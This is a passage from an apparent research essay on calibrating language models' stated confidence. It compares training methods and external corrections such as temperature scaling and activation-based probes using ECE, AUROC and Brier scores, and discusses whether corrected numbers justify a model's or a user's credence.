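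| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Damani's reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The second row clearly shows better calibration without better discrimination. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but made the model worse at ranking its answers. Combining it with the reward improved both.

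Wang and colleagues also say that the reward alone lowered ECE during training without raising AUROC. In the table, however, its AUROC on the mathematics tests was about 0.10 higher than the untrained model's. Outside mathematics, the gains look small compared with a simple baseline. Always stating the model's average accuracy there (about 45%) as the confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.25. The reward alone did worse, at 0.31, and the combination scored 0.23.

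Models trained with the reward alone were particularly poor at adjusting their confidence to difficulty. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, so it couldn't be calibrated on both. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model trained the same way, had an ECE of 0.078 on the easier problems, 0.303 on the hard ones and 0.383 on questions from search-engine users. Adding CalibSFT reduced these to 0.053, 0.127 and 0.228. It also made average confidence follow accuracy more closely from one test to another. A model could achieve that just by recognising kinds of question. But recognising the test can't explain the AUROCs in the table, because they are averages of figures calculated separately for each test.

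### Correcting the numbers from outside

A user can get calibrated numbers from a model without retraining it. Temperature scaling, a common method, converts each confidence p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a number T chosen to fit the past record, and converts back. For Gemma 3 4B after its second round of training, a T of 2.4 changes 95% to 77% and 5% to 23%, almost exactly the shares that were right at each level. The Brier score improves from about 0.21 to 0.175, while the AUROC stays at 0.774.

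Such a correction works only while new cases resemble those in the record. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Platt scaling, which also shifts the log-odds up or down, gave Llama-3.1-8B an ECE of 0.129 on first answers to trivia questions. After pushback, the ECE was 0.264, no better than without correction. More elaborate correctors have similar trouble. Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to predict which of the first model's answers were right. Between HotpotQA and the unfamiliar sets, its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24 and its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The model that had learned to state its own confidence kept its AUROC, which is some evidence that it was using information the second model lacked or had not learned to use.

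Zhang and colleagues got better results by including the pushback in the record. They trained a small network to read the model's activations at every stage of a conversation, with the share of right answers at that stage as its target. For Llama on trivia, the network's ECE was 0.050 on first answers and 0.023 after pushback. They report that the network also did well on the two question sets it hadn't trained on, though the users in those conversations argued in the same ways as the users in the training data.

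Dunn's and Tang's theories both apply to a model's credence, so by their standards a program that corrects only the reported confidence does not make the credence any better justified. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in an answer, and a program outside it prints "77%". The program changes neither the credence nor anything the model does because of it. If the model goes on to delete a file without checking that it has the right one, it is still acting on 0.95.

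The corrected number can, however, justify the user's credence, as any calibrated reading can, at least for questions like those in the record. If she has just spent ten minutes arguing with the model, the record may not cover conversations like hers, so the number may not justify her credence.

But whether the system uses a corrected number matters more than whether the correction comes from outside the model. We count what people see through glasses as their own perception, and a corrected number that the system uses could play a similar part. Zhang and colleagues built a system like this, called ConfChat. As the model writes, their network rates the candidates for the next token, and the system chooses using both that rating and the model's probability. The correction then affects what the system says, as a credence would. If calibration justifies anything here, it is a state of the model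 and the network together.

Training with a scoring rule builds the correction into the model's weights, but it need not make the model better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A model could learn to write "77%" wherever it used to write "95%" and change nothing else. This would improve its calibration but not its AUROC, as with temperature scaling. To find out whether the model's credence had also changed, a researcher would have to examine its other behavior, such as whether it now checks a file before deleting it.
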